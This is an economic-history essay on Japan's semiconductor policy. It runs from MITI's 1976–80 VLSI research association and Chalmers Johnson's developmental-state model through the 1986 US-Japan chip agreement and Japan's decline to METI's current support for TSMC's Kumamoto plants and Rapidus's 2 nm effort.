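# Japan's semiconductor revival, from the VLSI project to Rapidus

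## The developmental state and the VLSI project, 1976–1980

Japanese companies led the world in memory chips in the 1980s. Their main product was DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the standard working memory of computers, which stores each bit of data as a small electric charge. DRAM chips from different makers are close to interchangeable, so makers compete on price and on how many bits they can fit on a chip, both of which depend largely on manufacturing technique. From 1976 to 1980 five Japanese electronics companies researched that technique together, in a project that the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) supported and the government partly financed. Governments in the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan later set up joint research programmes, often with the Japanese example in mind. MITI became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in 2001,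 and since 2021 it has been spending far larger sums to bring advanced chipmaking back to Japan. The old question of what MITI's project achieved therefore has some practical importance again.

### Johnson's model of MITI

The best-known account of the ministry is *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), by the American political scientist Chalmers Johnson. He wanted to explain how the Japanese economy had grown 55-fold between 1946 and 1976, and he thought the usual explanations (national character, free markets, lifetime employment, American protection) gave too little weight to the state. He considered Japan a developmental state, which makes economic growth its main aim and steers private firms towards chosen industries while leaving them in private hands. He saw the United States as a regulatory state, which policed the rules of competition, such as how large a firm may grow, but took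 no view on which industries the country ought to have.

A small elite bureaucracy is at the centre of the model. Japan's economic ministries attracted the most talented graduates of the best universities and, according to a summary of the theory by E-International Relations, chose their officials by national examination, regardless of election results. Politicians have to leave these officials room to work, which the China Research Center (2014), citing Johnson, describes as insulation from political demands that might derail the state's guidance of the economy. Johnson pointed to the budget, which Japan's parliament had amended only once since 1955.

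The state's methods also have to work through the market. MITI normally used incentives rather than orders. Only firms that followed its signals got tax breaks, permission to import foreign technology and easy access to capital. Sony and Honda did well without strong government ties, though Johnson thought there were few such cases to describe. The last element is a "pilot agency", a phrase Johnson borrowed from a Japanese commentator to describe one ministry that plans and coordinates industrial policy for the rest. MITI was his example.

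The ministry's signals had force because quite hard controls backed them. Until 1964 MITI allocated the foreign currency that companies needed for imports, and Johnson called this its decisive tool. A 1950 law also required its approval for every purchase of foreign technology and every joint venture, and MITI used that power to push down the royalties that foreign patent owners could charge. Credit mattered too, because large Japanese companies relied on bank loans (in 1972 their own capital came to about 16 percent of the total, against 52 percent in the United States), the banks depended on the central bank, and the central bank in practice answered to the finance ministry. These controls and the reliance on credit gave firms strong reasons to follow administrative guidance, meaning requests that have no legal force.

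By the mid-1970s much of this machinery had gone. The currency budget ended when trade was liberalised in 1964, and the controls on foreign capital and technology loosened from the late 1960s. One instrument that remained was the technology research association, a legal form in which competing firms carry out research jointly, often with state money. Mariko Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* traces it to a 1961 law that borrowed from a British scheme of 1917. Member firms could write off research equipment faster and paid less property tax on it. The government introduced the form because it was having to phase out direct subsidies to single companies, and from then on firms generally had to join a consortium to get significant research money. METI still uses the form, for instance for LSTC, a research body in its current chip programme.

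### The research association

VLSI stands for "very large scale integration", the packing of far more components onto one chip than the chips of the mid-1970s could hold. The fullest early account of the VLSI Technology Research Association is by Kiyonori Sakakibara (1983), in *From Imitation to Innovation*, a case study that draws on interviews with participants and the association's internal records. (Kiyonori and Mariko Sakakibara are different people.)

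Fear of IBM prompted the VLSI project. In 1975 there were rumours in Japan that the American company would release a "future system" built on VLSI chips by 1980. Tomisaburo Hashimoto, a powerful figure in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, said that Japan had too many computer makers to cope with "the monster, IBM". The resulting programme regrouped the industry into two camps, Fujitsu with Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, and NEC with Toshiba. It left out Oki Electric, which was in financial trouble, and consumer electronics firms such as Sony and Sharp. It also required all five members to staff one joint laboratory. Of the roughly forty subsidised research associations at the time, it was the only one with such a laboratory.

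The association started work in March 1976. Its joint laboratory researched "common and basic" technology, while each camp did applied work in its own laboratory. Yasuo Tarui, who managed the joint laboratory, later counted this division of work among the reasons for its success. He says in the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* that the joint laboratory left out design techniques close to actual products. Rivals could therefore share what they knew about the behaviour of silicon crystals without revealing their upcoming products.

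Even so, the companies spent about a year choosing research themes and half a year arguing over where to put the laboratory, which ended up in a wing of NEC's research centre in Kawasaki. About 100 researchers worked there in six teams. Three teams, led by people from Hitachi, Fujitsu and Toshiba, studied microfabrication, the drawing of very fine circuit patterns. Someone from MITI's own Electrotechnical Laboratory led the team on silicon crystals, while Mitsubishi led the processing team and NEC led the team on testing and devices. No team drew all its members from one company, although most members of the Toshiba-led team, for example, came from Toshiba.

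Tarui, who was on loan from the Electrotechnical Laboratory, listed the researchers he wanted and asked the companies to lend them, so the firms could not just send whoever they could spare. The association's managing director, Masato Nebashi, was a retired MITI official who stayed out of the science and managed relations among the staff. He left the evaluation of researchers to their home companies because he feared that the researchers would otherwise feel cut off. He often drank with them to hear their complaints, and one participant called his style "management by whisky". More formally, the managers deliberately included problems that concerned every team, such as the warping of silicon wafers, and all research rooms were open to everyone on Saturdays. Within a year of the project's end, IBM's Japanese subsidiary had hired Nebashi as an executive.

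By March 1980 the association had built three kinds of electron-beam lithography equipment, which used a beam of electrons instead of light to draw circuit lines one micrometre wide or less. It had also worked out how carbon and oxygen affect the quality of silicon. The members had filed more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Joint inventions by researchers from different companies made up 16 percent. Tarui conceded that this may look low but took it as a sign of real interaction, which seems fair given that the researchers' employers competed in the same market throughout.

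The project's effects on suppliers may have mattered as much. About fifty other companies, including Canon and Olympus, helped the laboratory build experimental machines. Imports supplied 70 to 80 percent of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment in the programme's first years, but about 50 percent by 1980. Kiyonori Sakakibara takes these figures from a study for the US Congress, which credited the programme with strengthening Japan's production and testing base. Tarui went further, claiming that the project had brought Japan level with IBM in semiconductor technology and ahead of it in electron-beam lithography. He was hardly a neutral judge, and the lead he claimed in lithography mattered less for DRAM than it might seem, since factories still printed memory chips with light and used electron beams mainly to make the masks.

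### The money

The association spent about 70 billion yen over the four years, or $288 million at the exchange rate Kiyonori Sakakibara uses. About 30 billion yen of this came from the government as interest-free loans that the firms had to repay. To the extent that they did repay, the subsidy was only the interest the government did not charge.

Later publications often give a much larger figure for the project's cost. Mariko Sakakibara's *Knowledge Sharing in Cooperative Research and Development* (1999) puts it at 130 billion yen, 22 percent of it public, and dates the project from 1975 to 1985. That public share comes to 28.6 billion yen, almost exactly the 29 billion that METI reports as the government's share of a 73 billion yen project. Since the government money is the same in both accounts, the difference of nearly 60 billion yen must be company money, most likely from the years after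 1980 that only the longer dating includes.

In an average year, the project spent two or three times what the five firms could otherwise have spent on semiconductor research, according to the case study. But the head of Texas Instruments said his company alone could and did spend on that scale, and Bell Laboratories was reportedly putting 1,500 people and $117 million into VLSI.

### Did the project cause Japan's rise?

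METI's 2018 white paper credits the association's technical success for the rise in Japan's share of the world semiconductor market from 28 percent in 1975 to 52 percent in 1988. It adds that products using the association's results sold for more than 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983. The ministry's purpose was to contrast Japan's subsidies with China's. It estimates that subsidies to the five firms and the association came to at most 0.3 to 0.5 percent of sales between 1973 and 1984, whereas Chinese chip companies received 1.3 to 4.1 percent of sales from 2009 to 2017.

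The figures do not justify the word "consequently". The period begins before the project and ends eight years after it, the comparison does not show what the five companies would have done on their own, and the ministry is assessing its own predecessor. The low subsidy figure also weakens the argument, because half a percent of sales is very little money to double a country's market share, unless the project was organised well enough to make a small sum very effective.

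That possibility can be tested because Japan organised many consortia. Mariko Sakakibara collected data on 237 of them from 1959 to 1992, with 1,171 participating companies. A first study, Branstetter and Sakakibara's *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998), found that frequent participation raised both a firm's research spending and its research productivity. In Sakakibara's later summary, each additional project per year was associated with 4 to 8 percent more patents per dollar of research.

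Branstetter and Sakakibara's follow-up, *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), uses a more demanding test. It covers consortia that began between 1980 and 1992, about 145 of them with usable data. With help from the Japanese Patent Office, they matched each consortium's goals to patent classes, then counted the members' patents in those classes before, during and after the project. They did the same for similar firms that had not joined. This comparison is essential because patenting may rise in a promising field with or without a consortium, and ministries tend to invite firms that are already strong. The benefit of joining appears large in the simpler versions of the test, but shrinks to about 5 percent, measured in American patents, in the strictest version, which allows each pairing of firm and consortium its own starting level.

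The members' advantage faded between the fourth and eighth years, just as most consortia were ending, and then grew again. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that firms were holding discoveries back. Many consortia owned the patents from their research, so a member had good reason to wait until the consortium closed.

The VLSI association predates the study's sample, but it can still be compared with the findings. Consortia did better when their members worked in similar technologies and when the research was basic, and the association fits both conditions well. They did somewhat worse when members sold competing products, as the association's members did, though this result is weaker. Kiyonori Sakakibara considered the joint laboratory the most important condition of the association's success, but centralising research made no measurable difference to patenting among the consortia with survey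 data, a small sample of 53. The size of the budget made little difference either. Branstetter and Sakakibara conclude that the design of a consortium seems to matter more than the money, so a cheap project may still have large effects.

Patents, however, are only an indirect measure of competitiveness. Mariko Sakakibara (1997), in *Evaluating government-sponsored R&D consortia in Japan*, examined competitiveness directly and found no clear connection between an industry's having consortia and its competitive strength. In 398 questionnaire responses, senior research managers at participating companies valued the consortia for training researchers and raising awareness of research in general, but did not think them critical to their companies' competitive position. Her 1999 paper adds that firms were more likely to cut their own research spending when their partners had similar technological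 capabilities, as the five VLSI companies did. Reducing duplicated work is one purpose of such a project, but it also makes the net addition to Japanese chip research smaller than the budget suggests.

Some estimates are higher. A study of government consortia in robot technology found a 13 percent gain in the research productivity of participating firms, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019). A gain of that size still falls far short of explaining a rise of 24 percentage points in world market share. The VLSI project was not typical, and it may well have had a larger effect than any of these estimates. It probably brought some process technology forward, and it gave Japanese equipment makers demanding customers at the right moment. But to have caused Japan's rise, it would need to have had an effect many times larger than anyone has measured for similar projects.

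### Who was steering

The project's history also fits poorly with the idea of MITI as a pilot agency. Kiyonori Sakakibara states that the proposal for a joint laboratory came from the Liberal Democratic Party, not from the ministry or the firms. MITI was sceptical of a massive joint effort and, with reason, expected strong resistance from the companies. In 1971 it had pushed six computer makers into three pairs to meet an earlier IBM challenge, and the partners, especially Hitachi and Fujitsu, had kept competing with each other. The companies also opposed the new plan, but gave way because they wanted the subsidies. Sakakibara's evidence for who proposed what comes largely from the Japanese press of 1975, so ministry files might still change this account. On the present evidence, politicians set the terms and officials carried them out, which reverses the division of labour in Johnson's model.

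MITI acted as the project's broker and administrator. It required detailed annual applications and quarterly statements for the money, and the two men who held the association together were a former MITI official and an engineer from a MITI laboratory. In January 1980, after American chipmakers complained of unfair "targeting" by the Japanese state, MITI announced that it would license the project's patents to American firms. The state, if not MITI itself, also deserves credit for the joint laboratory, because companies that had to be pressed into it would presumably not have built one by themselves.

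Other political scientists have made the broader case against Johnson. Richard Samuels's *The Business of the Japanese State* (1987), a history of energy policy, describes a relationship of "reciprocal consent", in which firms accept the state's jurisdiction over a market and in return keep control of it. The companies' behaviour in 1975 and 1976 fits this description rather well. Scott Callon's *Divided Sun* (1995) finds conflict nearly everywhere in MITI's high-technology consortia from 1975 onwards, both among the firms and between them and the ministry.

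Free-market critics went further and doubted that industrial policy had mattered much even in the boom years. *Japanese Economic Success* (1984), in the Cato Journal, challenged Johnson by name. The Heritage Foundation's *Industrial Policy* argued that Japan's government put a far smaller share of its research budget into private research than the American (50 percent) or West German (about 27 percent) governments did, and that it played an extremely limited part in financing industry in the 1950s and 1960s.

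Johnson answered this last point by arguing that a state that can steer bank lending and ration foreign currency does not need a large budget. He warned that a formal comparison of the two systems would miss most of the state's influence. The economist Hugh Patrick credited Japan's growth to private enterprise in fairly free markets, and Johnson replied by citing Patrick's own admission that the standard economic factors left over 40 percent of that growth unexplained. This is a fair objection, but the unexplained growth is not evidence for MITI in particular. In a later essay, *Political institutions and economic performance*, Johnson complained that most foreign observers preferred theories that drew attention away from the link between "soft authoritarian" politics and capitalist economics.

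Johnson's claim about the ministry was also more careful than his critics sometimes acknowledge. He granted that MITI was not the only important agent in the economy and that the state as a whole had not always been predominant. His history ends in 1975, when the ministry had already lost its strongest controls, so a weaker MITI in the VLSI project does not refute what he wrote about the 1950s.

One part of Johnson's theory does fit the project closely. He held that a developmental state outperforms others when the whole country agrees on a goal, and drifts when it does not. In 1976 everyone in the industry knew the goal was to match IBM by 1980, and Kiyonori Sakakibara lists that shared target and deadline among the conditions that helped the association succeed. The Fifth Generation computer project, which began in 1981, adopted the association's form of organisation, but it aimed to build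 intelligent machines that nobody had yet made, so it had no IBM product to catch up with.

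## The 1986 agreement with the United States and the decline that followed

Between 1978 and 1986, Japan's share of the world DRAM market rose from under 30 percent to about 75 percent, while the American share fell from 70 percent to 20 percent. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, gives MITI only a modest part in this rise. Japanese chipmakers invested an average of 28 percent of their sales in new plant and equipment from 1978 to 1985, compared with 16 percent for American chipmakers. Their ties to large banks let them keep building through recessions, so they had the capacity that American firms lacked when demand recovered.

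### How the dispute arose

A severe slump in 1985 turned American complaints into a trade case. Microcomputer shipments in the United States fell by 8 percent after growing fivefold in three years, and the memory market shrank by 60 percent. Of the American companies that sold DRAMs on the open market, only Texas Instruments and Micron, a small Idaho firm, stayed in the business.

In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' lobby, petitioned the U.S. government over access to the Japanese market. American firms made 83 percent of chip sales at home and 55 percent in Europe, but only 11 percent in Japan. Individual companies also complained of dumping, which here meant exporting chips for less than the production cost calculated by the importing government. Micron filed a case on 64K DRAMs (memory chips that hold about 64,000 bits), and Intel and two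 others filed one on EPROMs, a more permanent kind of memory chip. The Commerce Department then opened its own case on DRAMs of 256K and above. Clyde Prestowitz, a department official, came up with the idea because he wanted more leverage over Japan.

Both complaints were weaker than they looked. Japan had removed its formal import quotas in 1975, and the SIA could not name any government measure still in force that kept American chips out. Japan's big electronics companies made many of their own chips and bought others from long-standing partners. By the SIA's own numbers, foreign firms already had nearly 20 percent of the market, excluding the chips these companies made for themselves. As for dumping, the one Japanese company with verifiable figures earned more than 8 percent on its 64K chips in early 1985. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, attributes three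 quarters of that year's fall in American chipmakers' revenue to weak demand and a quarter to lost market share.

The legal process continued regardless. The Commerce Department's preliminary finding pointed to duties averaging almost 40 percent on the larger DRAMs, and the House of Representatives voted 408 to 5 for retaliation if Japan did not open its market. The two governments reached a deal shortly before midnight on 30 July 1986, a day before the deadline.

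### What Japan agreed to

The Commerce Department suspended its dumping cases in return for minimum prices, or "fair market values", on Japanese memory chips sold in the United States. Every quarter, the department calculated each company's minimum from the costs it reported, so companies with lower costs could charge less.

The text of the agreement, GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), includes cost rules for a further group of chips whose prices MITI was to monitor. General expenses such as research and selling had to be at least 10 percent of manufacturing cost, and profit had to be 8 percent of the two combined. For a chip that cost $2.00 to manufacture, general expenses of $0.20 would bring the cost to $2.20, and the 8 percent profit would bring the floor price to about $2.38. If a slump had pushed the market price down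 to $1.80, an American buyer would pay 58 cents, or 32 percent, more for each chip.

Old data make the increase larger, because chip costs fall quickly. If the manufacturing cost has dropped to $1.60 by the time the floor takes effect, current figures would give a floor of $1.90, but the buyer still pays $2.38. The DRAM floors came from separate agreements between the department and the companies. The first ones used old production data, and by late September 1986 the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled.

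A price floor in the United States alone would have raised costs for American computer makers and sent cheap Japanese chips to Europe and Asia, where American chipmakers also wanted to sell. The SIA therefore rejected an early MITI offer that covered only the American market. The final text committed Japan to monitoring costs and export prices for other countries "in order to prevent dumping", but did not specify what MITI had to do if it found any.

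The third element was a secret side letter on foreign companies' share of the Japanese market. In it, Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that this share would rise to slightly above 20 percent within five years, and said it considered this possible. The Americans treated this as a promise, but Japan denied having made one. The Americans could not publish the text to support their position while the letter was secret.

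### How MITI enforced the agreement

The European Economic Community complained that the deal raised prices for European buyers. It brought the complaint under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the World Trade Organization. The GATT panel's ruling, *Japan* (1988), describes in unusual detail how MITI restrained exports without any legal power over prices.

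MITI began with administrative guidance. Its minister and a senior official met producers and exporters in September 1986, and again in March and May 1987, and asked them not to sell below cost. MITI repeated these requests when firms did not comply.

It also tracked who was ignoring them by requiring producers to report their costs for each product and exporters to report their prices. Exporters who failed to report or reported falsely risked six months in prison or a fine of 200,000 yen, but there was no penalty for a low price itself.

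From November 1986 MITI checked these prices as part of export licensing, a system meant to keep sensitive technology from communist countries. In January 1987 it lowered the value above which a shipment needed a licence from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen. Applications almost doubled, and some licences took up to three months. Japan maintained that these delays were purely administrative and that no exporter had lost a licence over price.

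MITI published quarterly forecasts of supply and demand and told manufacturers that it expected their output to follow the forecasts. In February 1987 it recommended a 10 percent production cut.

Japan argued that none of this was binding, so any limits on exports were the companies' own choice. Article XI of the treaty prohibits export restrictions other than duties and taxes, whether a government applies them through quotas, licences or "other measures". The panel noted that the article refers to measures rather than laws. It accepted that not every ministry request could count as a measure, and set two conditions: firms must have sufficient incentives to comply, and the restriction must depend essentially on government action.

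The panel thought the incentives were clear by April 1987 at the latest. Exporters knew that Japan had made a commitment to the United States and that MITI had the data to identify anyone who undermined it. On the second condition, the panel looked at the months before January 1987, when controls were looser and some firms kept producing and selling as before. It also cited a paper Japan had given the Americans in April 1987, in which Japan said it had "exercised administrative guidance to achieve production cut-backs". The panel concluded that MITI's system differed from formal export control only in form, and that it violated Article XI. The licence delays were a separate violation. However, the panel found no evidence that Japan's efforts to open its own market favoured American chips over European ones.

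Japan gave way and, according to *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring* (Raghavan, 1989), told GATT members in March 1989 that it would collect prices only after export and abolish the forecast committee.

The ruling makes MITI look more powerful than it had been at the start. Companies evaded its guidance for months, and Irwin suggests that they felt MITI had abandoned them in the negotiations. In his account, American retaliation convinced them to comply. On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, $135 million of it for dumping in other countries and $165 million for lack of market access. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, since the tariffs showed companies why they should listen to the ministry. MITI's requests had carried force in the 1950s because it controlled foreign currency,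 but in 1987 it was a foreign government's threat that gave them force.

### Who gained

Memory became expensive just as demand for computers recovered. The price of a 256K DRAM, which would normally have fallen, rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Rising demand explains much of the increase, but MITI's production cuts had also discouraged investment in new capacity.

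Japanese chipmakers profited greatly from the shortage, earning an estimated $1.2 billion in 1988 on one-megabit DRAMs alone. Texas Instruments and Micron gained too, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years. Irwin cites a rough estimate that the agreement cost American chip buyers $1.2 billion, while American producers gained $260 million and foreign producers gained $835 million. If that is approximately right, foreign chipmakers, including the Japanese companies the agreement was meant to restrain, gained about three times as much from it as American chipmakers did.

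The computer makers took two years to organise against the price floors. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded their own lobby to oppose them, and American trade officials told the chip and computer industries to settle their differences. This led to a new agreement in June 1991, which dropped the floors and moved the 20 percent figure from the side letter into the main text, with a deadline at the end of 1992 and a proviso that the figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". Japan accepted the figure, and in return the United States lifted its remaining tariffs. The foreign share of Japan's chip market rose only from 8.6 percent in late 1986 to 13.4 percent in early 1991, but it reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992 before slipping to nearly 18 percent in mid-1993.

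Prestowitz defended the agreement in his book *Trading Places* (1988), although he admitted that it amounted to a cartel led by the Japanese government and called this "the supreme irony" for American free-traders. In his view American negotiators handicapped themselves by refusing on principle to ask for a market share. If they asked only for "access", Japan could always reply that they already had it. (Irwin corrects him on one point: the US trade representative did ask for 20 percent, in Tokyo in May 1986.)

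The market share provision supports Prestowitz's case fairly well. Irwin, who served on the staff of the president's Council of Economic Advisers in 1986 and 1987 and is critical of import targets, thinks MITI's pressure on buyers and a greater American presence in Japan probably produced the increase. He finds little evidence that it came instead from a shift in Japanese demand towards products such as Intel's microprocessors.

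The price floors are much harder to defend. No American company returned to making DRAMs, and U.S. Memories, a consortium set up to make them, collapsed in January 1990 for lack of money and committed customers. Bown (2020) argues in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War with China* that some Japanese producers used their cartel-like profits to develop the next generation of chips, and that the memory shortage created an opening for South Korea and later Taiwan.

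### Why Japan's share fell

In its semiconductor strategy of June 2021, METI put Japan's share of world chip sales at about 50 percent in 1988 and 10 percent in 2019. It blamed the trade conflict with the United States, but also said that Japanese firms had failed to adapt when chip design and manufacturing separated, and that their customers in Japan had been slow to digitalise. It added that national research projects had relied too much on Japanese partners, and that Japanese companies had cut investment while South Korea, Taiwan and China built up theirs with state support. METI did not show how much each cause mattered.

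The agreement cannot have directly caused much of the decline. Japan's share was still rising two years after the signing, and the price floors, which ended in 1991, made its companies richer. The target for foreign market share did reduce Japanese firms' sales at home. But even if Japan bought two fifths of the world's chips, a rise in the foreign share of its market from under 9 to 20 percent would account for less than 5 points of the 40-point fall in Japan's world share.

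The agreement's indirect effect, through Korea, was probably larger. Samsung had entered the DRAM business in 1983 with technology licensed from Micron, and high prices came at a good time for a newcomer. South Korea's share of American chip imports rose from roughly 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989, although a change in customs categories makes the comparison imprecise. By the early 2000s four companies, none of them Japanese, supplied 80 percent of the world's DRAMs. Trade barriers alone do not explain Japan's decline, because Korean producers faced them too. Hynix, one of the four, was subject to anti-subsidy duties in the United States, Europe and Japan for much of the 2000s and survived, though with help from state-owned banks.

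The strong yen explains less of the decline than it seems to. The currency strengthened from about 240 to the dollar in September 1985 to about 130 in 1988, which raised the dollar cost of making chips in Japan. Yet Japan's market share grew in those years, partly because a stronger yen also raises the dollar value of sales within Japan. The yen peaked in April 1995 and did not return to that level for more than fifteen years, while Japan's share kept falling.

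The change in how the industry worked probably mattered more. In 1987 the Taiwanese government put $100 million into TSMC, a foundry, or company that manufactures chips designed by others. Small design firms could now enter the market without paying for a factory. Growth was also shifting away from memory chips, Japan's speciality. The memory market grew almost 15 percent a year from 1984 to 1988 but only about 7 percent a year from 1988 to 1992, while growth in microprocessors and similar chips accelerated to more than 20 percent. Japanese companies dominated the industry's top ten in 1990, but Bown notes that none remained there by 2020.

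Japanese companies could also have taken advantage of these developments, so their own choices must be part of the explanation. Fujimura (2009), in *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, argues that Japanese companies had succeeded in DRAMs by keeping the best equipment and materials to themselves, either making them in-house or buying them from dependent suppliers. From the late 1990s the technology became too complex for one company to master all of it, and suppliers had to sell worldwide to pay for their own research. Korean and Taiwanese rivals could then buy good equipment too, and they used it more productively.

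### Repeating the VLSI formula

Japan responded to the decline by setting up more consortia. Two of the largest date from 1996, and their executives described them in the National Research Council's *Current Japanese Partnerships* (2003). Selete, a joint company of eleven Japanese electronics firms, developed manufacturing processes with a budget of about $100 million, all from industry. ASET did earlier-stage research, for instance on new ways of printing circuits, and received almost $370 million from the government over five years. That was about three times what the VLSI association had received from the state, before adjusting for inflation, and it paid for contract research, whereas the earlier money had been a loan.

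By the usual measures ASET's research went well. Its first phase led to 246 patent applications and 1,288 technical disclosures, but Fujimura reports that it earned little appreciation. Most of the results were supposed to improve manufacturing equipment, yet the equipment makers had no direct part in running the research. (ASET's director did count equipment suppliers among its 41 members, so they seem to have belonged to it without having much influence.)

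Later projects divided work that belonged together. A consortium called MIRAI was to choose new insulating materials, and Selete was to build transistors with them. But the right material depends on the transistor's structure and vice versa, so the two ended up doing nearly the same research. Although they shared a building, their researchers learned of each other's results only at open seminars and conferences.

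The companies also withheld what mattered most to them. One Selete engineer told Fujimura that the leading firms were ahead of the consortium and would use its processes only if their own failed. Most members ran their own development in parallel, duplicating spending the consortia were supposed to save them.

Fujimura thinks the VLSI association had an easier task than later consortia. Around 1980 the printing equipment largely determined how small a circuit could be, so rivals could work together on that machine. Twenty years later each manufacturing step affected the others. In copper wiring, for example, the polishing machine has to grind the metal and the soft insulator around it at the same speed, which requires the chipmaker, the equipment maker and the materials supplier to share what they know. He preferred the model of IMEC, a Belgian research centre where a supplier can test its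 machine on a shared production line without revealing how it works. His account relies partly on interviews and does not measure the consortia's commercial value, but it is consistent with Branstetter and Sakakibara's finding that the design of a consortium matters more than its budget.

The state also tried to save one company, Elpida, directly. NEC and Hitachi had formed it in 1999 by merging their DRAM businesses, and it later took over Mitsubishi Electric's and became Japan's last large DRAM maker. In 2009, after memory prices collapsed, METI approved a rescue plan under which the state-owned Development Bank of Japan invested 30 billion yen. This was about as much as the government had lent the whole VLSI association, but it was small compared with the debts of some 448 billion yen that Elpida had when it filed for bankruptcy in February 2012. Elpida's management blamed falling prices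 and the yen, which by then had risen above its 1995 peak. Micron, which had filed the first dumping complaint in 1985, bought the company in 2013.

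## Kumamoto, Rapidus and LSTC

METI's semiconductor strategy of June 2021 set out three steps for the revival. Japan would first secure factories for the chips its industries already needed, which led to TSMC's plants in Kumamoto. It would then learn to mass-produce the next generation of chips, a task taken on by a new company, Rapidus. Finally, it would develop technology for the longer term. The ministry still used this sequence in *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会*, an April 2026 briefing for its advisory committee on next-generation chips.

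Several laws authorise METI's support for the chip industry. A 2021 amendment to a law on 5G networks allows METI to subsidise up to half the cost of an advanced chip factory, and the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 covers older types of chips, chipmaking equipment and materials. A separate research fund, originally for communications technology beyond 5G, pays companies to do research under contract. In 2025 parliament amended a 1970 law on information processing so that a METI agency could buy shares in a chipmaker and guarantee its loans. In every case firms apply for support and accept conditions in return, so METI cannot compel a firm that does not want its money.

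In November 2024 the cabinet promised at least 10 trillion yen of public support for chips and AI over seven years, hoping to generate more than 50 trillion yen of public and private investment over ten years. By April 2026 the government had budgeted 3.29 trillion yen of the promised support, part of it for AI models.

### TSMC in Kumamoto

TSMC runs its Kumamoto business through a subsidiary, JASM. In February 2024, TSMC announced that it would own about 86.5 percent of JASM, with Sony's chip business, the car parts maker Denso, and Toyota owning the rest. The first factory cost about $8.6 billion, and METI agreed to pay up to 476 billion yen of that. The factory has been in volume production since the end of 2024. It makes chips of the 28 to 12 nm generations, which are far from the leading edge, but camera and car makers need them in large numbers.

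METI promised up to 732 billion yen towards the second factory's cost of about $13.9 billion. TSMC started building the factory in 2025 to make 6 nm chips, but in February 2026 it told the Japanese government that it planned to make 3 nm chips there instead.

In return for the subsidy, TSMC has to keep producing for at least ten years and raise output when chips are scarce. Since May 2025 METI has also required outside experts to assess each new factory project before approval and then every year until the obligation to produce ends.

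The first factory was a fairly safe use of public money. TSMC brought a manufacturing process that already worked in Taiwan, and two of its partners, Sony and Denso, wanted the chips. The state got production capacity in Japan, though under foreign ownership and without a Japanese company learning to make the most advanced chips. Rapidus is supposed to learn to make those.

### Rapidus and its technology

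Toyota, Denso, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, the memory maker Kioxia and MUFG Bank founded Rapidus in 2022, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). At the time, the most advanced logic chips made in Japan, which process data rather than store it, were roughly of the 40 nm generation. Rapidus intended to skip the generations in between and make 2 nm chips as a foundry.

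Rapidus's technology comes from IBM, the company Japan had organised the VLSI project to catch up with. Rapidus and IBM announced a partnership in December 2022. According to the Government of Japan (2024), IBM had developed the 2 nm chip and Rapidus would mass-produce it. IBM no longer ran chip factories, so Rapidus received a laboratory process rather than a production line it could copy. Rapidus sent engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, and joined a programme at IMEC, the Belgian research centre, to work on printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. METI's *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (2026) sets out this work year by year. In April 2025 Rapidus started a pilot line at its factory in Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido.

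Rapidus aims to be faster than TSMC, though it does not expect to beat it on volume. Chip factories process wafers, the silicon discs on which they make chips, in batches at some steps. Rapidus plans to process them one at a time at every step, so that it can measure the result on each wafer and correct the process sooner. METI's reviewers thought this would help, although a new factory's process needs many corrections.

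A foundry at this stage has to get three things working, and Rapidus has so far shown one in public: the transistor, the switch from which chips are built. An electrode called the gate turns the current through a narrow channel on and off. As transistors shrink, the gate controls the channel less well, and current leaks through even when the switch is off. In the previous design, the gate covers three sides of the channel. At 2 nm, chipmakers use a gate-all-around transistor, in which the gate wraps around all four sides of very thin stacked sheets of silicon. Rapidus made such transistors at Chitose in July 2025 and confirmed that they switched. This was real progress for a three-year-old company, but its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many working chips it had produced, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025).

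The SRAM cell is a harder test. SRAM (static random-access memory) is the fast memory inside a processor. A standard cell holds one bit in a loop of four transistors and uses two more to read and write it. The six have to match closely, and an advanced processor contains hundreds of millions of cells. If a chip has 300 million cells and one in 100 million fails at random, the average chip has three bad cells, and only about 5 percent of chips have none. Manufacturers add spare cells to replace faulty ones, but that works only if faults are already rare. SRAM therefore gives an early indication of yield, the share of chips that work.

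The government's approval of the project specifies a circuit very like this cell. METI's *変更後の選定実施計画の概要* (2025) defines the chip Rapidus is to make as one containing a circuit of six gate-all-around transistors in at most 0.0187 square micrometres. That description fits an SRAM cell, and the maximum area is that of a square about 137 nanometres on each side.

Customers also need a process design kit, the set of layout rules, transistor models and other data that lets their engineers design a chip for a particular factory. The models have to predict how the finished transistors will behave, so a foundry cannot complete the kit while its process is still changing substantially. Rapidus released a first version for evaluation in December 2025 and was due to release the full kit by March 2027.

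### The money

The research fund is by far the largest source of money. METI approved ceilings of 70 billion yen for fiscal 2022, 260 billion for 2023, 590 billion for 2024, 802.5 billion for 2025 and 631.5 billion for 2026, a total of 2.354 trillion yen. The state also bought shares through the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), the METI agency that the 2025 law authorised to invest. It paid 100 billion yen in February 2026 and 150 billion in June.

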